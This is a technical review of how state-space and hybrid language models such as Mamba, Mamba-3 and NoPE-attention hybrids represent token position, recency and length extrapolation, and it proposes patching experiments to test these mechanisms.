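In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." Each list ended with the start of an earlier statement, such as "Mike likes", which the model had to complete. The lists contained 8 to 128 statements, and the researchers tested 50 lists for each position of the queried statement.

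Recall was best for statements near the start and end of the list and worst in the middle. Psychologists call these two advantages primacy and recency. The dip was shallower when the statements used different verbs than when they all used the same one, possibly because a distinctive verb gives the model a second cue for finding the right statement.

Cumulative decay would produce a recency advantage, since the latest statements have faded least. Airlangga and colleagues tested this by inserting random tokens between the list and the query, which moved every statement further from the query without changing its index. Recall fell at all positions, especially for the most recent statements. The recency advantage therefore depends on distance from the query, not on absolute position.

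Decay can't explain primacy. Within a channel, the first statement's contribution goes through all the decay steps that a later statement's does, plus earlier ones, so it always fades at least as much.

To find out how the model retains early statements, the researchers looked for channels with slow decay. A channel qualified if more than 70 percent of its state entries kept at least 70 percent of the first token's contribution until the end of the list. Many of these channels were in layer 17. They then set the decay to zero at the first statement in the qualifying channels of three layers. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while the same change in randomly chosen channels had little effect. Recall also dropped in a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, though less so for lists of 32 statements, where the model often failed to recall the first statement even without the change.

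This is good evidence that recall of the first statement depends on slow channels, and it agrees with Endy and colleagues' results on factual recall. It doesn't explain why the first statement is recalled better than the middle ones, because a slow channel retains the middle ones at least as well. The intervention is also less specific than it seems, because under the layer's update rule, a decay of zero at a token erases everything the state held before that token but still adds the token's own contribution.

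Mamba normally starts each text with a state of zeros. In another experiment, Airlangga and colleagues instead filled the initial state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1. Recall in the middle improved and the curve became flatter, so the zero initial state may favour early items. Adding unrelated text before the list would test this. If the first statement then lost its advantage, that advantage would be due to its closeness to the start of the text rather than its place in the list.

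### Items in the middle of the context

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* compares probe accuracy by position on two tasks: finding the value for a key among 35 key-value pairs, and answering a question using one of 13 documents. The probe receives the vector at the last token of the prompt and predicts where the relevant pair or document was. The table shows average accuracy for items in the middle, at each model's best layer.

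| Task | Transformers | Hybrids | Recurrent models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value pairs | 88.2% | 98.2% | 40.7% | 9.1% |
| Documents | 51.7% | 43.2% | 15.2% | 14.3% |

The recurrent models averaged more than 90 percent on both tasks for items at the end of the context, so the probe works on their vectors.

The models in each group differ in size and training data, but Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters and a version with some attention layers can be compared more closely because they were trained on the same text collection. On key-value pairs, accuracy over all positions peaked at 79.8 percent for Mamba-2 and 99.9 percent for the version with attention layers.

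A low score may mean that the state lost the item, that the model failed to bring it to the last token, or that the item arrived without information about its position. Probing the state directly would separate the first possibility from the other two. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) does this by giving Mamba models a phonebook and training probes on each layer's recurrent state, first just after the target entry and then after later entries. This makes it possible to track one entry as more entries follow it.

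### Does the state sink mark the start of a text?

Many transformers direct a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Jiang and Zhang use "state sink" for a rise in Mamba's step size at boundary tokens, including line breaks. At the start marker, the state is still empty, so the large step erases nothing and only writes the token into the state more strongly.

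Jiang and Zhang sorted the heads of Mamba-2 by the input to the softplus function that produces the step size. For each head, they averaged this input over each of four classes of token, including start markers, line breaks and punctuation, and subtracted the head's average on other tokens. A head responds to a class if the difference is at least 0.5. Heads that respond to no class are called silent, those that respond to one are specialists, those that respond to two are dual heads, and those that respond to three or four are generalists.

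In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 5.0 percent of heads specialized in the start marker and 35.4 percent were dual heads. A large step size is therefore not a reliable sign that a text has just begun.

The start marker normally appears only at the beginning of a text, so even the specialists may respond to the marker itself rather than its position. In Mamba-2's first layer, the step size depends only on the current token, so a marker in the middle of a text would produce the same step size as one at the start. Heads in later layers could also respond to position. Moving or removing the marker would show whether they do.

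The first version of *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) divided the sink into a small "execution" set of start specialists and a much larger "detection" set that ordinary probes miss. The revised version is more cautious. Dual heads respond similarly to start markers and line breaks, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads at matching depths reach 0.82 to 0.86, so the similarity is weak evidence of a shared function.

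The large step size also seems to contribute little to how the specialist heads work. Changing the part of their step size that depends on the token raised the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. With these heads silenced, the 2.7-billion-parameter model failed in all 30 trials to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token text. It succeeded in every trial when intact, and also when an equal number of randomly chosen heads were silenced. The specialist heads are important for recall, but the results don't suggest that they mark a position.

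A different kind of sink is tied to the first position. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that interactions between tokens in Falcon-Mamba concentrate increasingly on the first token in deeper layers. They explain this with a simplified model in which the first token receives nothing from the others, and later tokens drift from layer to layer towards its direction or the opposite one. The proof assumes that all layers have the same weights and all channels the same step size and decay. Such a process would give the first token a special role without providing an index for the tokens after it.

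### Failure beyond the training length

Many recurrent models get much worse on texts longer than those in training, even though having a fixed-size state and no position embeddings might seem to let them handle texts of any length.

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba-2 models by hiding a five-digit number in a long filler text. Every model except the smallest recalled the number almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and poorly or not at all beyond 16,000. At those longer lengths, the models failed even when the number was close to the end. Fading alone would not explain this, because the models should still have recalled recent tokens.

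Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to forget, so old content interfered with new content. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads they plotted still kept more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. They then removed old content without retraining. For each head, they subtracted what remained of the state from $r$ tokens earlier:

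$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \left(\bar{A}_t\,\bar{A}_{t-1}\cdots\bar{A}_{t-r+1}\right)h_{t-r}$$

The result contains only what the last $r$ tokens wrote. This reduced the loss on long texts.

They attribute the failure to a state that is too large for the training texts. If everything in a training text fits into the state, the model can do well in training without learning to forget. The minimum training length at which models learned to forget grew linearly with the size of the state. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved the number with almost perfect accuracy from texts of 256,000 tokens.

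Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose the broader explanation that models fail when a long text produces states unlike any that occurred in training. They give the training length of the official Mamba-2 models as 2,048 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues give 8,000, so the two papers differ on where extrapolation begins.

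To measure how much the start of a text affects a later prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu delete the first $t$ tokens and compare the model's predictions at position $T$:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|\,q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T})\,\right|$$

Here $q(v \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the remaining text. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.2. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting just the earliest tokens had a large effect on predictions about 8,000 tokens later. But deleting them also shifts the index of every remaining token, so the score can't separate the effect of losing those tokens from the effect of absolute position. Replacing the earliest tokens instead of deleting them would keep the indices the same.

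The remedies all train the model on sequences that start from a nonzero state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave three Mamba-2 models 100 extra training steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, and tested them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Initial state in the extra training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
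| Final state from an unrelated text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

The third method, state passing, works as well as the fourth even though the earlier text is irrelevant. Training on realistic states therefore mattered more than training on long texts. State passing extended the range to 128,000 tokens with 500 training steps.

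A model can have low perplexity while ignoring distant text, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested recall. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token texts with the fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved a hidden number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. The gains were smaller on a copying task. Small models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27 percent of characters correctly at length 300 without state passing, and 47 percent with it.

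Longer training can also make models worse at handling long texts. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model began to fail on them only after training on more than 7.5 times the text that a standard rule recommends for its size. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) that longer training also harms extrapolation in transformers, so they too can overfit to the training length. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, extended Mamba-2's range at least fourfold on two long-context benchmarks. Recurrent models also differ in how well they extrapolate. In a comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that Mamba-3 extrapolates strongly where Mamba-2 falters.

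### Position, capacity or unfamiliar states

These failures may occur because the model depends on a token count that exceeds its trained range, because the state is too small for the information in the text, or because the state's values are unlike those in training.

The absence of position embeddings doesn't rule out the first cause. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tests models that generate text in blocks and were trained on 1,024 tokens. At twice the training length, a model with attention and rotary encoding retrieved a hidden number in 12 percent of cases, and a Mamba model did so in 76 percent. At 16 times the training length, the rates were 0 and 22 percent. The Mamba model had no rotary encoding, but its retrieval still got worse with length.

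A state can also change with position without any encoding. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the spread of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Chen and colleagues used a text containing only line breaks and saw the values in some heads grow sharply beyond the training length. Such a text contains almost nothing to remember, so a shortage of capacity probably didn't cause the growth. The size of the state's values must carry some information about how many tokens have passed, but neither study tested whether the model uses it.

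Capacity limits retrieval. According to the theory in *On the Importance of Gating* (2026), retrieval without decay fails as texts grow because too many old items interfere. With decay, the model can retrieve only items within a certain distance of the query. But state passing fixes much of the failure without enlarging the state, so capacity can't be the main cause of the rise in perplexity. Capacity may still limit copying, which requires the model to keep every token.

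Searching for a state that works is a more direct test of capacity. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. An optimized state performed well on long inputs and outperformed an attention baseline. The state was therefore large enough, but the models didn't construct a good one. The same search on text would show whether this holds for language models.

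Unfamiliar states are the best-supported explanation for the rise in perplexity. Large values alone are not enough to cause it, because models trained with state passing had larger states than the originals at almost all positions and still worked. Extreme growth causes a separate problem, numerical overflow. *SANE* (2026) reports that in a model related to DeltaNet, the size of the state exceeded $10^{19}$ and the computation overflowed after about 20 million tokens. Bounding the state prevented this over 100 million tokens.

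State passing doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of a token count, because a count beyond the trained range is itself an unfamiliar state. Starting sequences from borrowed states also breaks the link between the state and the token's position, so a model that had relied on a count would learn to stop using it. Chen and colleagues' subtraction is also ambiguous, because it removes interference, unusual values and any accumulated count together.

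A cleaner experiment would leave the weights alone. The experimenter would save the state from far beyond the training length, then continue from it with a short passage that contains a new fact and a question about it. If the model fails, the distance between fact and question isn't the reason. The experimenter could then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if recall recovers |
|---|---|
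| Use an equally long earlier text with far fewer distinct facts | Capacity |
| Give each head's state its usual mean and variance | Unfamiliar values |
| Replace only the directions that predict the token index with their values from an earlier position | A token count |

The second change could also reset a count that the model stores as the size of the state, so the third is the more specific test for position. That test would need the same controls as the erasure experiments, including equally large changes in random directions. If only the change to the index directions restored recall, that would be direct evidence that the model uses absolute position.

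## Applying the tests to models without short convolutions or position encodings

The patching experiments on names and recall relied on a short convolution that an experimenter can edit separately from the recurrent state. Mamba-3 has no such convolution. Its recurrence mixes neighbouring tokens, and its state rotates as well as decays. Many recent hybrids have also dropped position encoding from their full attention layers. Researchers have mainly retrained these designs and measured their activations, which shows less directly than patching how the models handle position.

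### A width-2 convolution inside the recurrence

To turn the differential equation behind Mamba into one update per token, a designer has to approximate what the input adds to the state during each step. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use only the input at the end of the step. *Mamba-3* uses a weighted average of the inputs at both ends. Let $v_t = B_t x_t$ be the product of the write vector and the content at token $t$, both now computed from that token alone, and let $a_t$ be the decay. Leaving the rotation aside for now, the update is

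$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,a_t\,v_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t\,v_t$$

The layer computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If $\lambda_t = 1$, the middle term vanishes, leaving Mamba-2's update. Otherwise, the layer convolves what it writes to its state, using a width of 2 and weights that depend on the text.

To see what this convolution can do, follow $v_j$ through the state. It enters at token $j$ with weight $\lambda_j \Delta_j$. At the next token, the middle term adds more of the same $v_j$, and after that it only decays. Its weight at any later position $t$ is

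$$\left(a_{j+1} \cdots a_t\right)\left(\lambda_j \Delta_j + (1-\lambda_{j+1})\,\Delta_{j+1}\right)$$

The next token therefore helps determine how strongly the layer stores the current one. Suppose the decay is 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every token. The weight of $v_j$ is then 0.05 at its own position, 0.09 one token later and 0.081 two tokens later. Under Mamba-2's rule, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. With constant settings, the two rules differ only in the weight of the current token.

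This convolution can't do everything that Mamba's short convolution does. In the recall example, a single Mamba layer can store 3 under C because its short convolution has already combined them. Mamba-3 instead adds two products of a key and content, one with both from C and one with both from 3, so neither product links the two tokens. A single Mamba-3 layer therefore has no direct way to store the pair under this equation, and an earlier layer would first have to bring C to the position of the 3.

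### What the biases contribute

Mamba-3 also adds learned constants, called biases, to the write vector $B$ and the read vector $C$. If these are $b$ and $c$, the match between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $j$ becomes

$$(C_t + c)\cdot(B_j + b) = C_t \cdot B_j + C_t \cdot b + c \cdot B_j + c \cdot b$$

The last term is the same for every pair of tokens. It carries some of each token's content to later positions regardless of what the tokens are, with a weight set by the step size and the decay. If those hardly vary, the result is a long convolution whose weights shrink with distance. *Mamba-3* proposes this convolution-like effect as a hypothesis.

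The ablations used models with 440 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No biases, no mixing with the previous input | 16.68 |
| Mixing only | 16.49 |
| Biases only | 15.81 |
| Both (the standard Mamba-3) | 15.72 |
| Both, plus a short convolution | 15.85 |

Putting a short convolution back didn't lower perplexity, so it is optional in this design, at least by that measure. The biases account for most of the improvement, lowering perplexity by 0.77 to 0.87, while the mixing lowers it by 0.09 to 0.19. Another comparison lists a slightly different perplexity for the standard model, 15.69, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

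That second comparison is also a reason to doubt that the biases work mainly as a convolution. Without any biases, perplexity was 16.52. A bias on $C$ alone lowered it to 15.98, about two thirds of the full gain. With only that bias, $b$ is zero, so the constant term $c \cdot b$ disappears and leaves $c \cdot B_j$, which depends on the earlier token's content. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a fixed function of distance.

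The starting values of the biases matter too. Biases fixed at 1 gave 15.80, but trainable biases that started at 0 gave 16.57, no better than having none. Training evidently doesn't produce useful biases from that starting point, much as it often doesn't produce a recurrent substitute for the convolution.

### Rotation as a position signal

Mamba-3's state consists of complex numbers, which we can treat as pairs of real ones. At each token, the layer shrinks each pair and rotates it by an angle that depends on the text.

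Rotation lets a state track parity, which is whether the input has an odd or even number of ones. The state starts as the pair (1, 0), rotates by 180 degrees for every 1 in the input and stays the same for every 0. For the input 1 0 1 1, the first entry of the pair becomes -1, -1, 1 and then -1. It ends at -1 because the number of ones is odd. A state that only shrinks can't change sign in this way.

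The same rotation affects how the layer reads earlier tokens. Let $\varphi_t$ be the angle for one pair at token $t$, and let $R$ be a rotation. By position $t$, whatever token $j$ wrote has turned through all the angles since, so the match between the two tokens is

$$C_t^{\top}\,R(\varphi_{j+1} + \varphi_{j+2} + \cdots + \varphi_t)\,B_j$$

Rotary encoding in attention has the same form, but with a constant angle for each pair. If that angle is 30 degrees per token, a turn of 90 degrees always means a distance of three tokens. In Mamba-3, each angle is the step size multiplied by another number that the layer computes from the token, so a filler word may add nothing to the total. Like the decay, the total angle accumulates from token to token, but it measures distance in tokens only if the angles barely depend on the words.

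Rotation changes an input's direction without changing its size, so the input's age can't be mistaken for its strength, as it can with decay. But a pair returns to its starting direction after 360 degrees, so it can't distinguish distances that differ by a full turn. To tell longer distances apart, a layer needs several pairs that turn at different rates. The total rotation, like the cumulative decay, doesn't depend on the order of the tokens in between.

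*Mamba-3* tests this ability on parity and on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The training sequences grew to at most 160 tokens, and the test sequences had 256. Scores are scaled so that guessing gets about 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
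| Mamba-3 with fixed angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative values allowed | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Fixed angles encode relative position exactly, yet the model that uses them fails at parity. Parity requires a rotation that responds to ones and ignores zeros, so success shows that the state can count a particular kind of token, but not that a Mamba-3 language model tracks how many tokens have passed. Testing that would require measuring how much the angles vary with the text in a trained language model.

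### Position in attention layers without an encoding

The full attention layers in hybrids have also changed. According to Dawes and colleagues, developers first used rotary encoding, then partial rotary encoding, and most recently no position encoding (NoPE). Their main example is Kimi K3, a 2026 language model that alternates full NoPE attention with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a relative of DeltaNet in which each channel of the state has its own decay.

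In earlier work from 2022, Haviv and colleagues used probes to find absolute position in models made only of NoPE attention. They conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. A model could do this, for example, if a head spread its attention evenly and only the first token carried a marker. The marker's weight at the $n$th token would then be $1/n$, which falls from 0.100 to 0.091 between the 10th and 11th tokens but by only about a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st. This would fit their observation that the probe's predictions became less precise later in the text.

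Hybrids seem to behave differently. In *SWAN-GPT*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025) trained probes on attention-only NoPE models and on hybrids that alternate NoPE attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens. According to Dawes and colleagues' summary, the probes could predict absolute position in the attention-only models but not in the hybrids. The hybrids' full attention layers have the same causal mask, so they could have learned to count tokens. A probe can miss information that is present, so the result doesn't prove that they didn't, but it makes relative position the more likely signal. Dawes and colleagues set out to explain where that signal would come from.

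### From shared content to attention scores

Their explanation begins with the local layers. Suppose a sliding-window layer gives equal weight to the last $w$ tokens, including the current one, and that the vectors it averages are unrelated and equally long. This is roughly the situation at the start of training. Two outputs $d$ tokens apart then have $w-d$ of their $w$ terms in common, and their cosine similarity is

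$$c_{\text{window}}(d) = 1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d < w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ beyond}$$

With a window of 64, outputs 16 tokens apart share 48 terms and have a similarity of 0.75. Once the window is full, this similarity does not depend on where the two tokens are in the text.

A full attention layer with equal weights averages everything since the start. If the later output averages $n$ tokens, the earlier one averages $n-d$, all of which the later one includes. The similarity is then

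$$c_{\text{full}}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{n}}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, the similarity is 0.9995 at a distance of 1 and 0.995 at a distance of 10, so nearby positions are almost impossible to tell apart. The problem gets worse as the text grows, and at $n = 8{,}000$ the similarity at a distance of 10 is 0.9994. Zuo and colleagues found a recency bias in attention-only models, but on sequences of only about 30 tokens, where this dilution hardly matters.

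In this account, the position signal arises because the local layer copies some of the same tokens into two nearby vectors, which makes them similar. Neither vector needs to contain an index or a distance, and the signal appears only when a later layer compares them.

In the second step, the similarity must persist until the next full attention layer. The residual stream, normalization and feed-forward layers in between change it. A wide feed-forward layer with random weights keeps nearer vectors more similar than distant ones, but a trained one may not, so Dawes and colleagues measured the effect in a trained model with 350 million parameters. They compared the similarity at a distance of 1 with the similarity at 4,096. Normalization increased the difference between the two, while the feed-forward layers and the additions to the residual stream reduced it. The net change across each full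 attention block and each feed-forward block was small.

In the last step, attention has to convert similarity into higher weights for nearer tokens. A head's score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top} M x_j$, where $M$ combines the query and key projections. Suppose $M$ doubles every vector, and $x_i$ has length 1, with a similarity of 0.75 to a near token and 0 to a distant one. The scores are then 1.5 and 0, so the near token gets about 4.5 times the weight. A different $M$ could make the scores independent of similarity or even favour distant tokens. With random weights, $M$ favours neither near nor distant tokens on average, so the bias in the scores should appear only through training.

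Dawes and colleagues tested these predictions in hybrids with 120 million and 350 million parameters, trained on 12 and 24 billion tokens. Half of each model's attention layers used sliding windows, with seven window sizes from 64 to 4,096. From the start of training, vectors were more similar when they were closer together, and this recency bias grew with training and depth. Attention scores depended only weakly on distance at first but soon were higher for nearer tokens.

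Smaller windows produced a stronger recency bias in the residual stream and a lower loss. In most of these models, the sliding-window layers used rotary encoding, which itself tends to give recent tokens more weight. Dawes and colleagues therefore also trained versions with no position encoding in any layer. In these versions, window size had a larger effect on the recency bias, and models with large windows failed to learn language well. This would be expected if full attention relies on the local layers for position. But changing the window also changes everything else those layers compute, and they caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recency bias on the loss.

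Neighbouring words in real text are often related, which could make their vectors similar without any mixing. When the measurements were repeated on random tokens to rule this out, the recency bias in the residual stream remained, but it carried over to the attention scores less consistently.

They also trained models with KDA in place of sliding windows. If each step keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the old content, a simplified KDA layer outputs an average in which older tokens count less, and the similarity at distance $d$ is about $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 0.98$, this gives about 0.72 at 16 tokens and 0.27 at 64. The trained models showed the same pattern as the sliding-window hybrids at both sizes. A standard KDA layer also contains short convolutions, which the formula leaves out, so this result doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from the recurrent state.

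Dawes and colleagues measured activations but did not edit any. Their results are good evidence that attention in these hybrids favours nearer tokens, because the scores directly determine the attention weights. They are weaker evidence that the bias comes from local mixing, and they don't show how much the models' predictions depend on it. The signal is also coarse. With a window of 64, moving one token further away changes the similarity by only about 0.016, so a head would have difficulty using it to pick out the previous token. The local layers seem better suited to that.

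### Longer texts without rotary encoding

One reason to drop rotary encoding is that models with it often fail beyond their training length. Dawes and colleagues suggest that hybrids extrapolate better because the local signal stays the same at any text length. A constant local signal doesn't seem to be enough for the hybrids in *Mamba-3*, which had 1.5 billion parameters, five Mamba-3 layers for each NoPE attention layer, and a training length of 2,048 tokens. On two tests of finding a number hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens, the basic hybrid succeeded in 36.2 and 9.4 percent of cases. With an extra normalization step before the gate, it succeeded in 100 and 96 percent. A transformer with rotary encoding scored 0 on both. Neither hybrid had a position encoding in its attention layers, so the difference between them must have another cause.

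Liu, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tested rotary encoding more directly in *LAWCAT*. They converted pretrained transformers into models with gated linear attention and added width-4 convolutions to the queries and keys. For their main comparison, they converted a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using training texts of about 1,160 tokens, then tested whether it could find a passkey in filler text. When the converted model kept the transformer's rotary encoding, its accuracy fell to zero beyond 3,000 tokens. Without the encoding, accuracy remained high up to 8,000 tokens.

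The benefit of dropping rotary encoding was less clear with LoLCATs, an older conversion method that combines linear attention with a sliding window. Accuracy fell on texts of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and rose slightly on longer ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding can help on short texts but harms generalization to long ones, and that recurrence can capture order without it.

The passkey task is a limited test of that conclusion, because a model can find the only passkey in a text without knowing where it is. Accuracy can also collapse on longer texts for reasons other than position. Liu and colleagues' model had no rotary encoding in its standard form, yet when a normalization step was removed, its accuracy fell from 90 percent at 1,000 tokens to zero at 2,000.

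In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of removing the convolutions depended heavily on the task. Passkey retrieval changed little, but accuracy on a harder test, reproducing a long random identifier, fell from 56 percent to zero at 1,000 tokens. One likely reason is that the model can find each part of the identifier only from the part before it, much as in associative recall. Liu and colleagues trained each model three times and reported only the best run, so smaller differences in their results may be unreliable.

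### Attention in place of the short convolution

Another approach keeps the local mixing but replaces the convolution's fixed weights. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) does this in KDA and in Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate gates for erasing and writing. Both normally apply convolutions of width 4 to their queries, keys and values. Song and Chen use attention over the same four positions instead, so a neighbour's weight depends on its content as well as its offset. For example, the layer can give "Alice" a high weight at "Bob" in both "Yesterday Alice thanked Bob" and "Alice warmly thanked Bob", although the distance differs. The design still uses position encoding, because the attention window relies on rotary encoding to distinguish the offsets.

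In models with about 340 million parameters, the change lowered KDA's perplexity on web text from 11.12 to 10.92 and Gated DeltaNet-2's from 11.62 to 11.47. A dynamic convolution lowered Gated DeltaNet-2's perplexity by the same amount. Average accuracy on hidden-text retrieval tests rose from 38.8 to 43.6 percent for KDA and from 35.0 to 40.3 percent for Gated DeltaNet-2.

The table gives the average weight of each offset in the modified KDA model.

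| Vector | Current token | -1 | -2 | -3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 77.8% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Key | 55.9% | 32.4% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Value | 55.4% | 35.3% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

The query comes mostly from the current token, while the keys and values take about a third of their weight from the previous token. As in the earlier experiments on convolution width, most of the mixing reaches only one token back.

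To test whether the model uses what these weights add, Song and Chen chose a token and subtracted its contribution to the keys and values at the next three positions, leaving all attention weights and gates unchanged. They then measured how accurately the recurrent state returned the value it had stored at the chosen token. In the ninth of 18 layers, the edit raised the relative error by 0.021, while removing contributions of the same size from another token raised it by only 0.005. Restoring only the contribution at the next position reversed most of the increase. In this model, the copy at the next position therefore helps the state retain what it has just stored.

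The effect on the models' answers was much smaller. In texts with a hidden number, Song and Chen removed the copies of the number's last token in one layer. In the ninth layer, this lowered the probability of the correct first answer token by about 0.2 percent of its value in the KDA model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by about 0.8 percent in the Gated DeltaNet-2 model. Other layers could have supplied the same information. The edit may also have targeted the wrong token, because when a number spans several tokens, the first answer token depends mainly on the number's first token. The experiment shows that the copies change the state, but not whether retrieval depends on them.

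### Patching tests for the newer designs

The first test to run on Mamba-3 is the one Arora and colleagues used on small models. If a single layer can't join a key to the neighbouring value, restoring the vector at the value's position between two layers should recover the answer. If restoring the vector at the query's position recovers it instead, that would mean a single layer links the key and value in another way, perhaps by using the rotation.

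Testing the rotation itself requires a different edit. The experimenter would rotate one name's contribution to the state by the angle that, for example, ten more tokens would have added, without changing its decay. The prompt should include a question about order, such as which of two people was mentioned last. A switch to the answer that fits the new distance would be evidence that the model uses the rotation to track position, and random rotations of the same size should not produce that switch. A drop in accuracy would not be enough, because a wrong angle could simply make the name harder to retrieve.

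In hybrids with NoPE attention, an experiment could test whether the recency bias in the attention scores affects the model's answer. The test text would give the same key two different values, with the later one correct. The experimenter would measure the average score at each distance, then swap the distance-dependent parts of the two values' scores. If the model now gave the older value, its answer would depend on the bias. If the answer stayed the same, the content of the two passages might be enough to identify the later one.

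A second experiment could test where the bias comes from by removing the content that local layers had copied from neighbouring tokens, but only from the vectors that full attention uses to compute its scores. The values would stay the same, so the information available for retrieval would not change. If the preference for nearer tokens disappeared, local mixing would be its source. The control would be to remove equally large contributions from unrelated tokens, as Song and Chen did. In models with KDA, one run should remove what the convolution copied and another what the state carried, because either could make nearby vectors similar.

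Song and Chen's edit needs to cover every token of the hidden number and several layers at once. The test would be more sensitive on a text with two similar numbers, because the model would have to keep each number linked to the right words.
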